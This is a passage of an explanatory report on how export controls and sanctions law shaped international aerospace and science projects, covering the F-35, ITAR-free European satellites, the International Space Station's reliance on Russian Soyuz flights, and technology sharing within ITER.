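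In October 2002 the State Department approved a faster route, a "global project authorization" for unclassified, less sensitive technology. Officials could use it to clear an agreement between approved companies in about five days, and they cleared the first in four. But it required expensive electronic record-keeping, and only 3 of the 46 eligible American companies had used it by 2006. Those few used it heavily, reporting more than 400,000 exports between March 2003 and November 2004. The DoD Inspector General thought that weaknesses in the scheme amounted to a loss of control over critical technology, and wanted the project office to supervise the contractors more closely. The head of the F-35 project replied that monitoring exports was the State Department's job.

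### Turkey's removal and the "kill switch"

Turkey had paid $175 million towards development and was expected to buy 100 aircraft. In 2019 the United States removed it from the project because it had bought a Russian air-defence system, the S-400. Washington feared that F-35s flying every day within range of the system's radars would give Russia detailed knowledge of how the aircraft appears on radar, which Hunt says would be invaluable to Russia in a war. Turkey's removal showed that a country could pay its share, win contracts for its factories and still lose the aircraft after a political dispute with Washington, though it had little to do with source code or licences.

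European governments had a new reason to worry in March 2025, when the United States briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine. Rumours spread that the F-35 contained a "kill switch", a hidden means for Washington to disable another country's aircraft. The Pentagon office that runs the project denied it, as did Belgium's chief of defence and the Swiss defence ministry. No public evidence of such a switch has emerged, but the buyers cannot read the software to check because they don't have the source code.

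Washington could make the aircraft less useful without a kill switch. If it withheld spare parts or stopped updating the software, the fleet would become steadily harder to fly and fight with. Buyers worried about this long before 2025. A British company representative told Moore and colleagues that American policy changed too often for other countries to count on steady supplies and support. A country can protect itself against an interrupted supply of parts by keeping a large stock of spares, but that doesn't help with software that needs regular updates.

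The United States can relax its restrictions when it chooses. Hunt writes that Lockheed has opened parts of the F-35 to Israel, within limits, and that no other customer expects the same treatment.

### A fighter with three equal partners

Britain, Italy and Japan are now developing their own fighter, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), and have promised each other equal access to all its technology. Speakers from all three countries said at a London conference in May 2025 that each would keep the right and the means to develop its own version, with no restrictions on access to systems and software. These terms are close to what Drayson asked for in 2006.

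All three GCAP countries fly the F-35, and they may have designed GCAP to escape the same dependence. Hunt thinks they may be dissatisfied with the American approach but allows that it could be a coincidence. GCAP's terms are very different from those of the F-35, where BAE Systems, the largest foreign supplier, knows how its equipment connects to the aircraft but not what happens beyond that connection. They also differ from the approach that French speakers at the same conference described for France's joint fighter with Germany and Spain. That approach sounded to Hunt more like the F-35, with France as the main developer and the others as customers.

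The promise of equal access has already proved hard to keep. In April 2025 Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, complained publicly that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with Italy and Japan. Britain had itself spent years asking Washington to share the F-35's secrets.

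## Did American export rules push Europe to build satellites without American parts?

Britain had few good alternatives when it disliked the American terms for the F-35, but buyers of communications satellites had more choice. By the late 1990s, European companies were selling satellites about as good as American ones. If American export rules made a satellite slow to buy or hard to resell, a customer could go to a European builder, and the builder could look for European parts. Some did so after 1999, although the best-known "ITAR-free" satellites turned out to contain American parts that ITAR covered.

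### The launch failure behind the law

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed just after lift-off and destroyed Intelsat 708, a communications satellite made by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause before they covered more launches, so Loral formed a review committee with engineers from Hughes and other companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the committee met in California and Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral later admitted that the committee had given its report to China before consulting the State Department's licensing officials.

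Loral said that China had already traced the failure to a bad solder joint and had learned nothing significant from the committee. A team of officials from several American agencies disagreed, concluding that the committee's report might have helped China find the actual cause sooner, according to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*. The team worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, and that this could make all of China's rockets and missiles more reliable.

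The State Department had long licensed satellite exports. The Commerce Department took over some commercial communications satellites in 1992 and the rest in 1996, according to *Tilting at windmills?* (Burris, 2010). In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported a criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes, and later that year Congress voted to return satellites to the State Department and ITAR from 15 March 1999. Congress passed the law before the Cox Committee, the House inquiry into Chinese acquisition of American technology, approved its report on 30 December 1998, though later accounts often say that Congress acted on the committee's findings. Loral settled the case for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making business, agreed to a $32 million penalty in 2003.

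The law was much broader than the offence that prompted it. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that the offence was giving advice about a rocket, and that the satellite's export licence had never covered such advice. Congress responded by treating every commercial satellite and its parts as weapons, even when the customer was an ally, and by taking away the President's power to reclassify them. No other technology with civilian uses had that status in American law, according to *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (Departments of Defense and State, 2012).

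### How one part could control a whole satellite

ITAR still covers a part inside a larger product, so a French company that put one American valve in a satellite needed the US government's permission to deliver the satellite to a customer in another country. No other country controlled the re-export of foreign satellites in this way. The Commerce Department's rules normally required no such permission if controlled American parts made up less than 25 per cent of a foreign satellite's value.

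The US government usually approved exports to friendly countries, but its policy was to refuse all ITAR exports to China. A satellite with any ITAR part therefore couldn't be sold to a Chinese customer. It also couldn't be launched on a Chinese rocket, which was relatively cheap, even if the customer was from another country.

Alcatel Space, a French company, began advertising an ITAR-free satellite in 2002. The U.S. State Department's *Blue Lantern Post-Shipment End Use Check On Satellite Components* (2008), a cable to the American embassy in Paris, lists three satellites built for China that were described as ITAR-free. The first, APStar 6, launched in April 2005. All three used a version of Alcatel's standard Spacebus 4000 design.

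The State Department doubted that the satellites were free of ITAR parts. Since 1999 it had approved 56 licences and agreements for the Spacebus family, some for as little as four valves or a batch of fuses. It asked the manufacturer, which had become Thales Alenia Space after two mergers, for parts lists. The company offered a broad description of the satellites but said French law and commercial confidentiality prevented it from handing over the lists, according to *Thales Preliminary Response to Blue Lantern End Use Check* (U.S. Embassy in Paris, 2008).

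For years Thales had accused the State Department of adding ordinary parts to the Munitions List to block sales to China. In 2013 it dropped that position and said American suppliers had been misclassifying ITAR parts as commercial or dual-use since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. The State Department agreed that the suppliers, not Thales, were responsible for any violations. One supplier, Aeroflex, had shipped 100 chips customised for the Spacebus 4000 and had relied on Commerce Department guidance to classify such products. It accepted an $8 million fine, half of it suspended to reflect its spending on improving compliance, according to SpaceNews.

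The manufacturer's "ITAR-free" satellites contained American parts that it had believed ITAR did not cover, but its suppliers had been wrong about some of them.

### How much of the market did American companies lose?

Every published measure shows the American share of the satellite market falling after 1999, by between 10 and 45 percentage points. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) provides three of the measures, and *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Pentagon, provides another. The largest falls appear in The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* and in congressional testimony, reported by SatNews (2009), from the Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body.

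| Source | What it measures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | The same, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
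| Van Atta and colleagues | Exports of commercial geostationary satellites | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (2000–06) |
| The Space Review | Manufacture of commercial communications satellites | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
| SatNews | Satellite exports | about 70% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

The count of satellites in all orbits makes the earlier American share look especially high, because American companies built most of the large fleets of small satellites launched in the late 1990s. The geostationary figures, which cover the big, expensive satellites that stay above one point on the equator, leave out those fleets and are a better guide to competition between American and European builders.

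The trade association's figures compare two single years, and 2005 was a bad one for American companies. Van Atta and colleagues put the American share of revenue at 37 per cent in 2005 and 75 per cent in 2006. So few satellites are launched each year that a handful of launches can change that share.

According to The Space Review, Alcatel was by far the greatest beneficiary of American export policy, and its market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. But its first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until 2005. If the figures count satellites when they are launched, as the industry's revenue statistics do, ITAR-free satellites contributed nothing to that rise. Alcatel could still have won customers who were tired of dealing with American builders but didn't mind a few American parts.

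### Did ITAR cause the fall?

Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, said in 2010 that European companies were using freedom from American controls as a selling point, and that this was drawing away customers and some of the best scientists and engineers. American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The government had denied fewer than 1 per cent of their applications, and they blamed most of the losses on slow processing. In a later survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security, 257 organisations said export controls had encouraged foreign customers to design out American parts or avoid buying them. Respondents estimated that they lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012.

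These surveys are good evidence that companies found the rules costly, but weaker evidence of how many sales they lost. A company that loses a contract rarely knows whether it would have won under different rules, and many respondents wanted the rules relaxed.

The clearest case of a lost customer is Telesat, a Canadian satellite operator. It bought 15 American satellites before 1999, then ordered its next three from Astrium, a European builder, and told an American vendor that export controls were the reason. Van Atta and colleagues found no other major customer that had left American manufacturers for good. The Space Review says Arabsat also turned away from its traditional builder, Lockheed Martin, in 2003, but Van Atta and colleagues say Arabsat had never bought an American satellite.

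China also stopped ordering satellites subject to American controls, and by about 2006 it had placed at least six orders with European and Israeli suppliers instead. American companies lost that business because of a deliberate policy towards China, but Congress had not intended them to lose Telesat as a customer.

The timing of the fall makes it hard to argue that ITAR caused most of it. A satellite typically goes up two or three years after the customer orders it, and the revenue statistics count it in the year of launch. Customers must have ordered most of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before the new law took effect. Yet the American share of manufacturing revenue had already dropped from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 52 per cent in those years, about half of the eventual fall.

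Hoffner, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds that the American share was recovering by 2009. It reached 69 per cent in 2013, the highest in that series, while satellites were still under ITAR. This is strong evidence against the view that ITAR was driving American companies out of the market. It doesn't show that the rules were harmless, since the share might have been even higher without them. The revenue figures also include government satellites, so heavy Pentagon spending could have raised the American share without any increase in exports.

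The collapse of the telecoms boom explains some of the earlier decline. Iridium and Globalstar, two American satellite operators, went bankrupt, and a third, Teledesic, cancelled its planned fleet. American builders had supplied most of the satellites for such fleets, so they had more business to lose than builders elsewhere. Satellites were also becoming larger and lasting longer, so operators needed fewer of them.

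European competition was already growing before 1999. Alcatel and the companies that became EADS, Astrium's parent, had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s. Eutelsat, a large European operator, had always bought from European builders. The French government owned part of Alcatel. The Space Review blames ITAR for much of the American decline but concedes that the effect of French policy needed more study.

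Van Atta and colleagues found "little quantitative evidence" that export controls had reduced the main American builders' success abroad, but thought the controls had probably encouraged other governments to develop their own space industries. Both conclusions are reasonable. European companies would have taken a good part of the market anyway, and ITAR gave them an extra argument to use with customers and government funders.

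### What the rules cost European projects

The European Space Policy Institute (ESPI), a think tank in Vienna, wrote in 2018 that no European space company had ever been refused an American licence for commercial work on the open market. According to the US Departments of Defense and State, the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licence applications in 2011 for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and most of the rest with conditions. Only 0.3 per cent were denied or sent back for lack of information.

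European companies still faced paperwork, uncertainty and unpredictable delays. In one case that Van Atta and colleagues describe, an application waited six months before officials began to consider it. A European customer that sent a faulty American part back for repair had to wait for another licence to get it back. Nobody has added up how much time European satellite projects lost to such delays, and ESPI says the effect on Europe has never been assessed precisely.

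ESPI thinks the rules affected European governments more clearly than companies, because Washington could decide whether to let those governments use American technology in projects with partners it distrusted. It cites the intense transatlantic talks in the 2000s over Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system.

The European Space Agency (ESA) had a different complaint, which faster licensing would not have solved. Even after the US government approved a part for export, ESA's engineers could not open it or examine how it worked. "With ITAR, it's the black-box theory," Jack Bosma, the head of ESA's quality department, told SpaceNews. If a manufacturer warned of a fault in a type of component, ESA could not inspect its own American units for it. The restriction also hindered ESA's plan for a database of equipment failures in orbit.

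ESA was therefore moving gradually towards ITAR-free parts for sensitive jobs. It and the German space agency paid the German company OHB for a small communications satellite that was eventually meant to contain only European hardware. Avoiding American parts could be expensive, because an American supplier with a large production run might charge much less than a new European supplier. European officials said they had found ways to work with the American rules, and one thought the rules had helped Europe's own launch company, Arianespace, which had presumably won launches that would otherwise have gone to China.

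### The reforms of 2014 and 2024

By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State were telling Congress that ITAR control of ordinary commercial satellites brought no noticeable security benefit, since buyers could get similar technology elsewhere. In early 2013 Congress gave the President back the power to reclassify satellites. In 2014 most commercial communications satellites, less capable Earth-observation satellites and thousands of types of parts moved to the Commerce Department's rules. Military satellites and 16 especially sensitive technologies stayed under ITAR.

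Many of the transferred parts could now go to 36 friendly countries without individual licences, and the 25 per cent threshold applied to most sales of foreign satellites that contained them. But Congress kept the ban on China. Under the policy the two departments had proposed, a European satellite with even one American connector designed for satellites would need a licence to go to China, and officials would be expected to refuse the licence. Making a satellite ITAR-free was no longer enough to sell it to China, because the Commerce Department's rules now blocked the sale as well.

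In October 2024 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences to export certain Earth-observation and satellite-servicing spacecraft to Australia, Britain and Canada. It also eased the rules on exporting some spacecraft parts to more than 40 countries, but kept the ban on China.

These changes removed much of the paperwork that had annoyed European companies, but Europe still wanted its own suppliers. ESPI noted in 2018 that Europe still depended on American rules it did not control, and that ITAR had never done enough economic harm to prompt an effective effort to end that dependence. The effort continues on a limited scale. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds work on critical space components that are free of ITAR and similar foreign restrictions. Europe is thus still designing around some American parts in 2025 and 2026 while buying others.

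## How did the space station partners work around export and sanctions law?

European satellite builders could avoid some American rules by leaving out American parts. The partners in the International Space Station could not do this, because they were building one spacecraft together. They divided it into large pieces, and each partner designed and built its own.

Europe and Japan each supplied a laboratory, Canada supplied a robotic arm, and Russia built and runs one of the station's two main segments. According to *NASA's International Partnerships* (2016), a report by the agency's independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General, officials feared for the security of American technology when Russia joined, so they kept technical exchange between the partners to a minimum. An engineer attaching a laboratory needs to know where the bolts go and what voltage to expect, but doesn't need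 the manufacturing drawings of the adjoining module.

By the end of the 1960s, NASA's principles for foreign projects already ruled out exchanging money or technical expertise. The station partners also avoid exchanging money where they can. Europe and Japan, for instance, covered their share of the running costs by flying cargo spacecraft to the station.

Building the pieces separately protected each partner's know-how, but the partners still depend on each other. The station cannot function without its Russian modules, and at least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to run the two segments, according to the news site SpacePolicyOnline in *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

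### What the 1998 agreement says about data

*Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA, gives the rules that the partner governments agreed to in 1998. Each partner must transfer whatever data and goods both sides consider necessary for it to meet its responsibilities. Data for interfaces, integration and safety normally passes without restriction. If those purposes require detailed design or manufacturing data, or related software, the sender may mark it as protected.

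The sender can mark export-controlled data so that the recipient may use it only for the station and needs written permission to share it with anyone but its own contractors. The sender can protect commercial secrets in the same way. Both sides must agree before any classified data is transferred, and the recipient must guard it at least as well as the sender does. A country that leaves the project must continue to protect the data it has received.

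One clause saves Europe a good deal of paperwork by treating data sent to ESA as sent to all the European partner states and to ESA's station contractors, unless the sender specifies otherwise.

However, Article 19 does not require any partner to break its own export laws, so ITAR still applied. The article is also much weaker on exchanges between companies. The governments promised only their best efforts to handle requests for these exchanges quickly, and left the transfers themselves to national law.

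Even data sent between partners could involve controlled technology. NASA needed encryption to send secure commands from the ground to the station, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) examined NASA's plans to export that technology.

### Where ITAR still caused trouble

The weakness on company exchanges mattered because contractors made up most of NASA's operations staff for the station. A task force that Congress had ordered to look for dangers to the station found that ITAR severely hampered these contractors when they needed to discuss technical data with foreign colleagues. The foreign partners objected to signing technical assistance agreements, which they considered redundant. The task force called the restrictions and the objections together "a threat to the safe and successful integration and operation of the Station" in SpaceRef's *Final Report of the International Space Station Independent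 Safety Task Force* (2007).

The task force wanted an ITAR exemption for the contractors by summer 2007, in time to train for the first flight of Europe's cargo ship. FlightGlobal's *Report recommends that NASA be exempt from ITAR* reported that the launch was planned for 25 July 2007 but expected to slip to 2008, and the ship flew in March 2008. The task force's warning was about training, so it is not evidence that ITAR caused the delay. The task force also judged the station programme "robust and sound" on safety.

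NASA's *Class Deviation from Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Part 25* (2025) allows a contractor to send technical data to a foreign partner without an ITAR licence if the exchange falls under an international agreement and NASA authorises it in writing.

The inspector general's evidence on ITAR covers NASA's foreign projects in general, and most of the examples are telescopes and satellites. Thirteen foreign space agencies named American export controls as an obstacle, and six of the seven NASA project managers interviewed said the controls harmed their projects. A licence or a technical assistance agreement could take six months, and the James Webb Space Telescope needed at least 200 of these agreements.

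Managers told the NASA Office of Inspector General that some partners' hardware had faults that NASA staff knew how to fix but could not explain to the partners. Managers had also asked partners to leave meetings, or had split meetings in two to avoid having to ask them to leave. In one case, a German official gave NASA a technical document, and NASA staff went through a lengthy process to get a licence to return it, although they didn't need one.

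Confusion of this kind may have contributed to the loss of the main instrument on Astro-E2, a Japanese-American X-ray satellite. The instrument failed about three weeks after the satellite's launch in July 2005 because of a fault in the cooling system. NASA's investigation found that the team had not carried out a plan for sharing data, mainly because people misunderstood what ITAR allowed, and listed this as a contributing factor. Managers had seen the risk but had not worked with NASA's export staff during planning.

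### The ban on paying Russia

A different law, the Iran Nonproliferation Act, came closer to keeping Americans off the station. The United States had invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to discourage it from selling missile technology. Russia agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international arrangement to limit such sales, and the United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million for work on the station. NASA paid about $800 million between 1994 and 1998, according to Squassoni and Smith (2005), in *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*. During those years, evidence grew that Russian organisations, some of them apparently under the Russian space agency, were helping Iran build ballistic missiles.

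The Iran Nonproliferation Act, which Congress passed unanimously, became law on 14 March 2000. It barred new American government payments to the Russian space agency, or any other part of the Russian government, in connection with the station. The president could lift the ban by certifying that Russia opposed proliferation to Iran and was making a sustained effort to prevent it, and that its space agency had made no proliferation-related transfers to Iran for at least a year. Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush made that certification.

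The Act allowed a few exceptions, including payments to prevent imminent death or serious injury aboard the station. In 2000 NASA tried to justify further purchases by reading "imminent" broadly, but gave up after members of Congress criticised it at a hearing that October.

Americans could still fly on Soyuz, the Russian spacecraft that also served as the station's lifeboat. Under a 1996 barter deal, Russia owed NASA the use of 11 Soyuz craft in return for other services. The Bush administration then cancelled NASA's own planned lifeboat because of rising costs. In January 2004, a year after the loss of the Shuttle *Columbia*, Bush announced that the Shuttle would retire in 2010. NASA was supposed to have a replacement by 2014 and hoped to have it by 2012.

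The last of the 11 Soyuz craft took off in October 2005 and was due to return in April 2006. After that, Americans could stay on the station only while a Shuttle was docked there. Once the Shuttle retired, they would have no way to reach the station unless NASA could pay Russia.

### How Congress made room for Soyuz

In July 2005 the administration asked Congress to permanently lift the restriction on buying Russian services. *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)* (Smith and Squassoni, 2005) describes the debate. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, argued that the main tools against proliferation would remain. Dana Rohrabacher, a congressman who had helped to write the ban, said that it "has not worked", because the United States had threatened Russia without offering it any reward for stopping proliferation. Losing access to the station could have damaged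 America's standing with its other partners.

Opponents could point to a State Department report from that August, which found that Russian organisations were still supplying missile technology to Iran. In May the House had declared that the Act should not be weakened for "lesser policy priorities", which some took to mean the station. There were also practical worries that Russia, as the only supplier, might charge exorbitant prices, and that NASA might lose some of its drive to replace the Shuttle.

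Congress agreed to a temporary exemption and required the president to report on every Russian recipient. The House also extended the Act's sanctions to Syria. A congressional source said in Arms Control Today's *Congress Amends Iran Nonproliferation Act* that if the administration was going to weaken the law, members wanted to strengthen it at the same time. Bush signed the change five months before the April deadline.

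| Exemption passed | Ran until | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | 1 January 2012 | Russia's obligation to carry Americans was about to end |
| September 2008 | 1 July 2016 | NASA needed to order Soyuz craft for 2012 |
| January 2013 | 31 December 2020 | The Shuttle had retired and had no American replacement |
| December 2019 | 31 December 2025 | Boeing's and SpaceX's new spacecraft were late |

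NASA had to return to Congress as early as 2008 to extend its exemption because a Soyuz took 36 months to build. Russia's war with Georgia that August put the extension in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008), but Congress passed it a month later inside a large spending bill. The next extension passed the House without debate, SpacePolicyOnline reported in *House Passes Senate Version of Indemnification, INKSNA, Exploration Bill*.

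By July 2019 NASA had bought 70 Soyuz seats for $3.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). It bought five from Boeing, which had obtained them in a legal settlement with the Russian manufacturer, and the other 65 directly from Russia for about $3.5 billion. Prices ranged from $21 million to $86 million for a round trip. The fear of high prices was reasonable, since NASA paid the most per seat when it had no other way to reach the station.

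### Delay or uncertainty?

Congress acted before every deadline, so NASA never lost its Soyuz seats to the ban. But the ban did block other purchases. NASA abandoned those it had planned in 2000, and until the 2005 exemption it could not buy cargo flights to the station on the American Atlas V, because that rocket had Russian engines.

Mostly, though, the law made planning uncertain. In November 2019 the inspector general warned that NASA and its European, Japanese and Canadian partners might soon have only one astronaut aboard in total, instead of three. That astronaut would have about five and a half hours a week for research. NASA could not pay for seats on Soyuz flights that launched or returned after December 2020 without another exemption. An exemption alone would not have prevented the shortage, because Russia would have needed three years to build another Soyuz. The threatened shortage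 came mainly from delays at Boeing and SpaceX, which had struggled with parachutes, engines and escape systems.

Congress extended the exemption the following month, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing in THUD*. SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020. Since 2022 the Americans and Russians have swapped seats without exchanging money, and in July 2026 they agreed to continue until 2030. The swaps may still need an exemption, because the Act also restricts payments in kind.

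### Did the exemptions defeat the law's purpose?

The ban was supposed to give the Russian space agency a financial reason to oppose missile sales. Supporters could cite as progress that the agency's former head had tightened security at many of its organisations and that Russia had improved its export-control laws. However, Squassoni and Smith note that American officials did not directly credit the Act for the new laws. Critics replied that the ban put pressure on the space agency but not on the Russian ministries of defence and atomic energy, which they blamed for other transfers to Iran.

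American intelligence reported that Russian organisations supplied missile technology to Iran in 2003, when the ban was fully in force, and again in 2006, after the first exemption, so it is hard to argue that either the ban or the exemption changed Russia's behaviour much.

The exemptions still gave up most of the ban's leverage. Russia wanted payment for Soyuz flights, and after 2005 it could get it without any certification of its conduct. Congress kept other sanctions, including a ban on station payments to anyone under sanctions for proliferation. But the threat to withhold Soyuz money was not very credible once carrying it out would have grounded NASA's astronauts.

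### China and the Wolf Amendment

NASA did not depend on China in this way, and Congress has kept its restrictions on NASA's work with China since 2011. The Wolf Amendment, a condition on NASA's funding, bars the agency from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless the work goes through a special certification process. Contractors may still buy ordinary commercial products from China. The amendment's supporters cited China's human rights record and the risk to American technology.

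By 2016 NASA had one active agreement with China. The two countries had exchanged data on subjects such as Himalayan glaciers and air traffic, most of it already public. The United States was less strict with Russia. When NASA suspended contact with Russian officials in April 2014 over the fighting in Ukraine, it made an exception for the space station.

Having each country build its own modules protected American technology from Russia, and it might have worked with China too. NASA's counterintelligence staff ranked China among the top cyber threats to the United States and said closer cooperation would require stronger controls. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, was more hopeful in 2014, arguing that the restriction only made it harder to bring China into American partnerships and substantially reduced what countries could pool for a mission to Mars.

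China built its own station, Tiangong, and launched the first module in April 2021. It landed a spacecraft on the far side of the Moon in 2019 and brought lunar samples back to Earth in 2020 and 2024. Little of this resulted from the Wolf Amendment. China's leaders approved a plan leading to a space station in 1992, almost two decades before the amendment passed in 2011, and the partners in the International Space Station had not admitted China before then either. ITAR already kept American spacecraft technology out of China.

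The amendment made it harder to offer China a role in a joint programme, though nobody knows whether China would have accepted one or would have built less on its own. The amendment does little to explain China's closer ties with Russia. The two countries signed a space exploration agreement in May 2014, a month after NASA suspended most of its contacts with Moscow.

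## How does ITER share technology among members with different export laws?

The space station partners kept technical exchange to a minimum because each could build its own modules. The seven members of ITER also build separate pieces, but they agreed from the start to share most of what they learn. The members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, so an American laboratory may have to send drawings that engineers from China and Russia will also see.

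### Paying in parts

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The European Union contributes about half the cost and the other members contribute 9.1 per cent each, mostly by sending parts, according to the news site Science|Business. Each member orders the parts from its own companies and laboratories through a "domestic agency". The United States is working on 12 of ITER's systems, and Russia is supplying 25.

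Contributing components to ITER gives each member's industry experience in building a reactor. The US Congress insisted on this when it authorised American participation in 2005, requiring that American firms make a share of the high-technology components at least proportional to American funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

The arrangement also means that one member's work often ends up inside another's. For example, the ITER Organization, the international body that runs the project, says Russia has trucked superconductor for the magnets from Podolsk, near Moscow, to a European factory that encases it in a metal jacket. The organisation's staff then have to install, operate and repair equipment from all seven members, and show French regulators that it is safe.

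### A duty to share and a right to refuse

The members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006, committing in Article 10 to "the widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate, on equal terms for every member. The ITER Organization must publish its scientific results after allowing a reasonable time for patents. Under Article 20, however, the agreement does not require a member to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its own export-control laws. The full text is in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

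If the two articles conflict, export law takes precedence, because Article 20 applies to the whole agreement. Akko Maas, then the ITER Organization's contact person for export control, said in *Export Control* (2013) that national laws have "primacy" under Article 20 and that the members are invited to work together within them. The agreement doesn't specify how ITER would obtain a drawing withheld under a member's law. The members promise only to consult each other, and they have no court or compulsory arbitration if that fails.

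Article 20 also bars members from using the technology they receive for anything but peaceful purposes, and from passing it to anyone else for making nuclear weapons.

### Old knowledge and new knowledge

The ITER agreement treats background and generated intellectual property differently. Background intellectual property is anything a member or its contractors acquired before the agreement came into force, or outside its scope. Generated intellectual property is what they produce while carrying out the agreement.

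Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has studied how to process tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that ITER will use as fuel, since the early 1970s. Unpublished know-how from that period would be background intellectual property. Los Alamos later worked on the conceptual design of a system to recover unburnt fuel from ITER's exhaust, and an invention made during that work would be generated intellectual property.

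The other members have much stronger rights to the exhaust invention than to the old know-how:

| Type of intellectual property | For other members' public fusion research | For other members' commercial fusion work |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free, permanent licence | Licence on terms at least as good as outsiders get |
| Background that ITER needs, not confidential | Free, permanent licence | Best efforts to offer a licence or the finished part |
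| Background that ITER needs, confidential | Best efforts to sell a licence or the finished part | Best efforts to offer a licence or the finished part |

The ITER Organization may use confidential background knowledge free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor, but it must keep that knowledge secret. A company can therefore supply ITER with a part made by a secret process without revealing the process to competitors in the six other member economies. A member that leaves ITER must keep honouring the licences it has granted.

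These licences are permissions from an invention's owner, and they don't replace a government export licence. A Chinese research institute could have the right to use an American invention for free and still be unable to receive the drawings.

The system works only if people know what exists, so domestic agencies and contractors record their background and generated intellectual property in a shared database, according to *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016). Specialists from all the members have met every year since 2009 to review the database.

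### The working group and its lists

The ITER Council, on which all the members sit, set up a working group on export control that includes officials from the members' licensing authorities. Maas wrote that the group helps the members understand one another's rules but does not interfere with their decisions. It therefore cannot grant a licence or speed one up.

The Export Control Working Group's main practical job in its early years was to work out which parts of ITER might need licences. The ITER Organization and the domestic agencies each drafted a list of items that might be controlled, and by October 2010 the organisation was preparing to reconcile the lists, according to its article *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo*. At its next meeting, in Shenzhen in September 2011, the group reviewed the lists and how to update them. It also planned to study differences in how the members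 and the organisation classify sensitive documents, according to the organisation's *Training days at the Chinese Domestic Agency* (2011). By then most of the organisation's staff had received export-control training.

Engineers can use the lists to see when to ask for advice, but each government decides what its own law covers. Many governments also want a signed statement of who will use an item and for what. By December 2013, the ITER Organization had issued 20 of these "end-user certificates" and received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions.

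### How an American laboratory releases its work

The Commerce Department handles most American exports to ITER, so the State Department's stricter ITAR rules, which troubled F-35 suppliers, rarely apply. Hollis and Maynard (2017) describe the procedure at Los Alamos in *Export Control Requirements for Tritium Processing Design and R&D*.

The laboratory first checks whether the work is on the Commerce Department's control list. Hollis and Maynard reviewed 19 entries that might cover tritium research and found that only two did. Most of the others covered shipping equipment or materials, which the researchers did not plan to do, or technology they were not using. The laboratory then asks where the information is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

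A laboratory can also ask Commerce to classify an item. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which manages the American contribution, asked about the exhaust system on 17 October 2007. Commerce replied two days later that the system and its technology belonged in the catch-all category for goods not on the control list, according to a document in the laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012).

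Goods in that category usually need no licence. Los Alamos obtained one for the exhaust technology anyway, probably because some of the partners' technical representatives had links to institutions under special American restrictions. The licence took effect 16 months after Commerce's ruling, but neither laboratory gives the date of the application, so some of that time may have passed before it was filed.

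Los Alamos obtained two more licences in 2011, for the fuel cycle and for a method of analysing hazards in the tritium plant. Each of the three licences lasted about ten years and covered the ITER Organization, all its member countries and their technical representatives. Los Alamos could therefore discuss the exhaust system with every ITER member under one licence, which must have saved a lot of time. F-35 suppliers, by comparison, sometimes waited months to add a name to an agreement.

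Publication is the other way to release information. If the agency paying for a study certifies in writing that the study is "fundamental research", the kind of work scientists ordinarily publish, Los Alamos can release the results and discuss them with foreigners. ITER's own export review can also approve a release. Hollis and Maynard found that many studies had passed through this process without restriction. Without certification or approval from the review, the laboratory may share the work only with the recipients named in a licence.

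Private companies have to work out more of the export rules for themselves. Oak Ridge told suppliers in 2012 that ITER's published design was free of export control, but that later improvements and production know-how might not be. It strongly advised them to contact the Commerce Department before sending anything.

### Did export control delay ITER?

ITER is behind schedule. Under the first plans, construction would end in 2016 and experiments would start in 2020. In 2016 the members moved the end of construction to 2025 and full operation to 2035. In July 2024 the ITER Organization delayed full operation again, to 2039.

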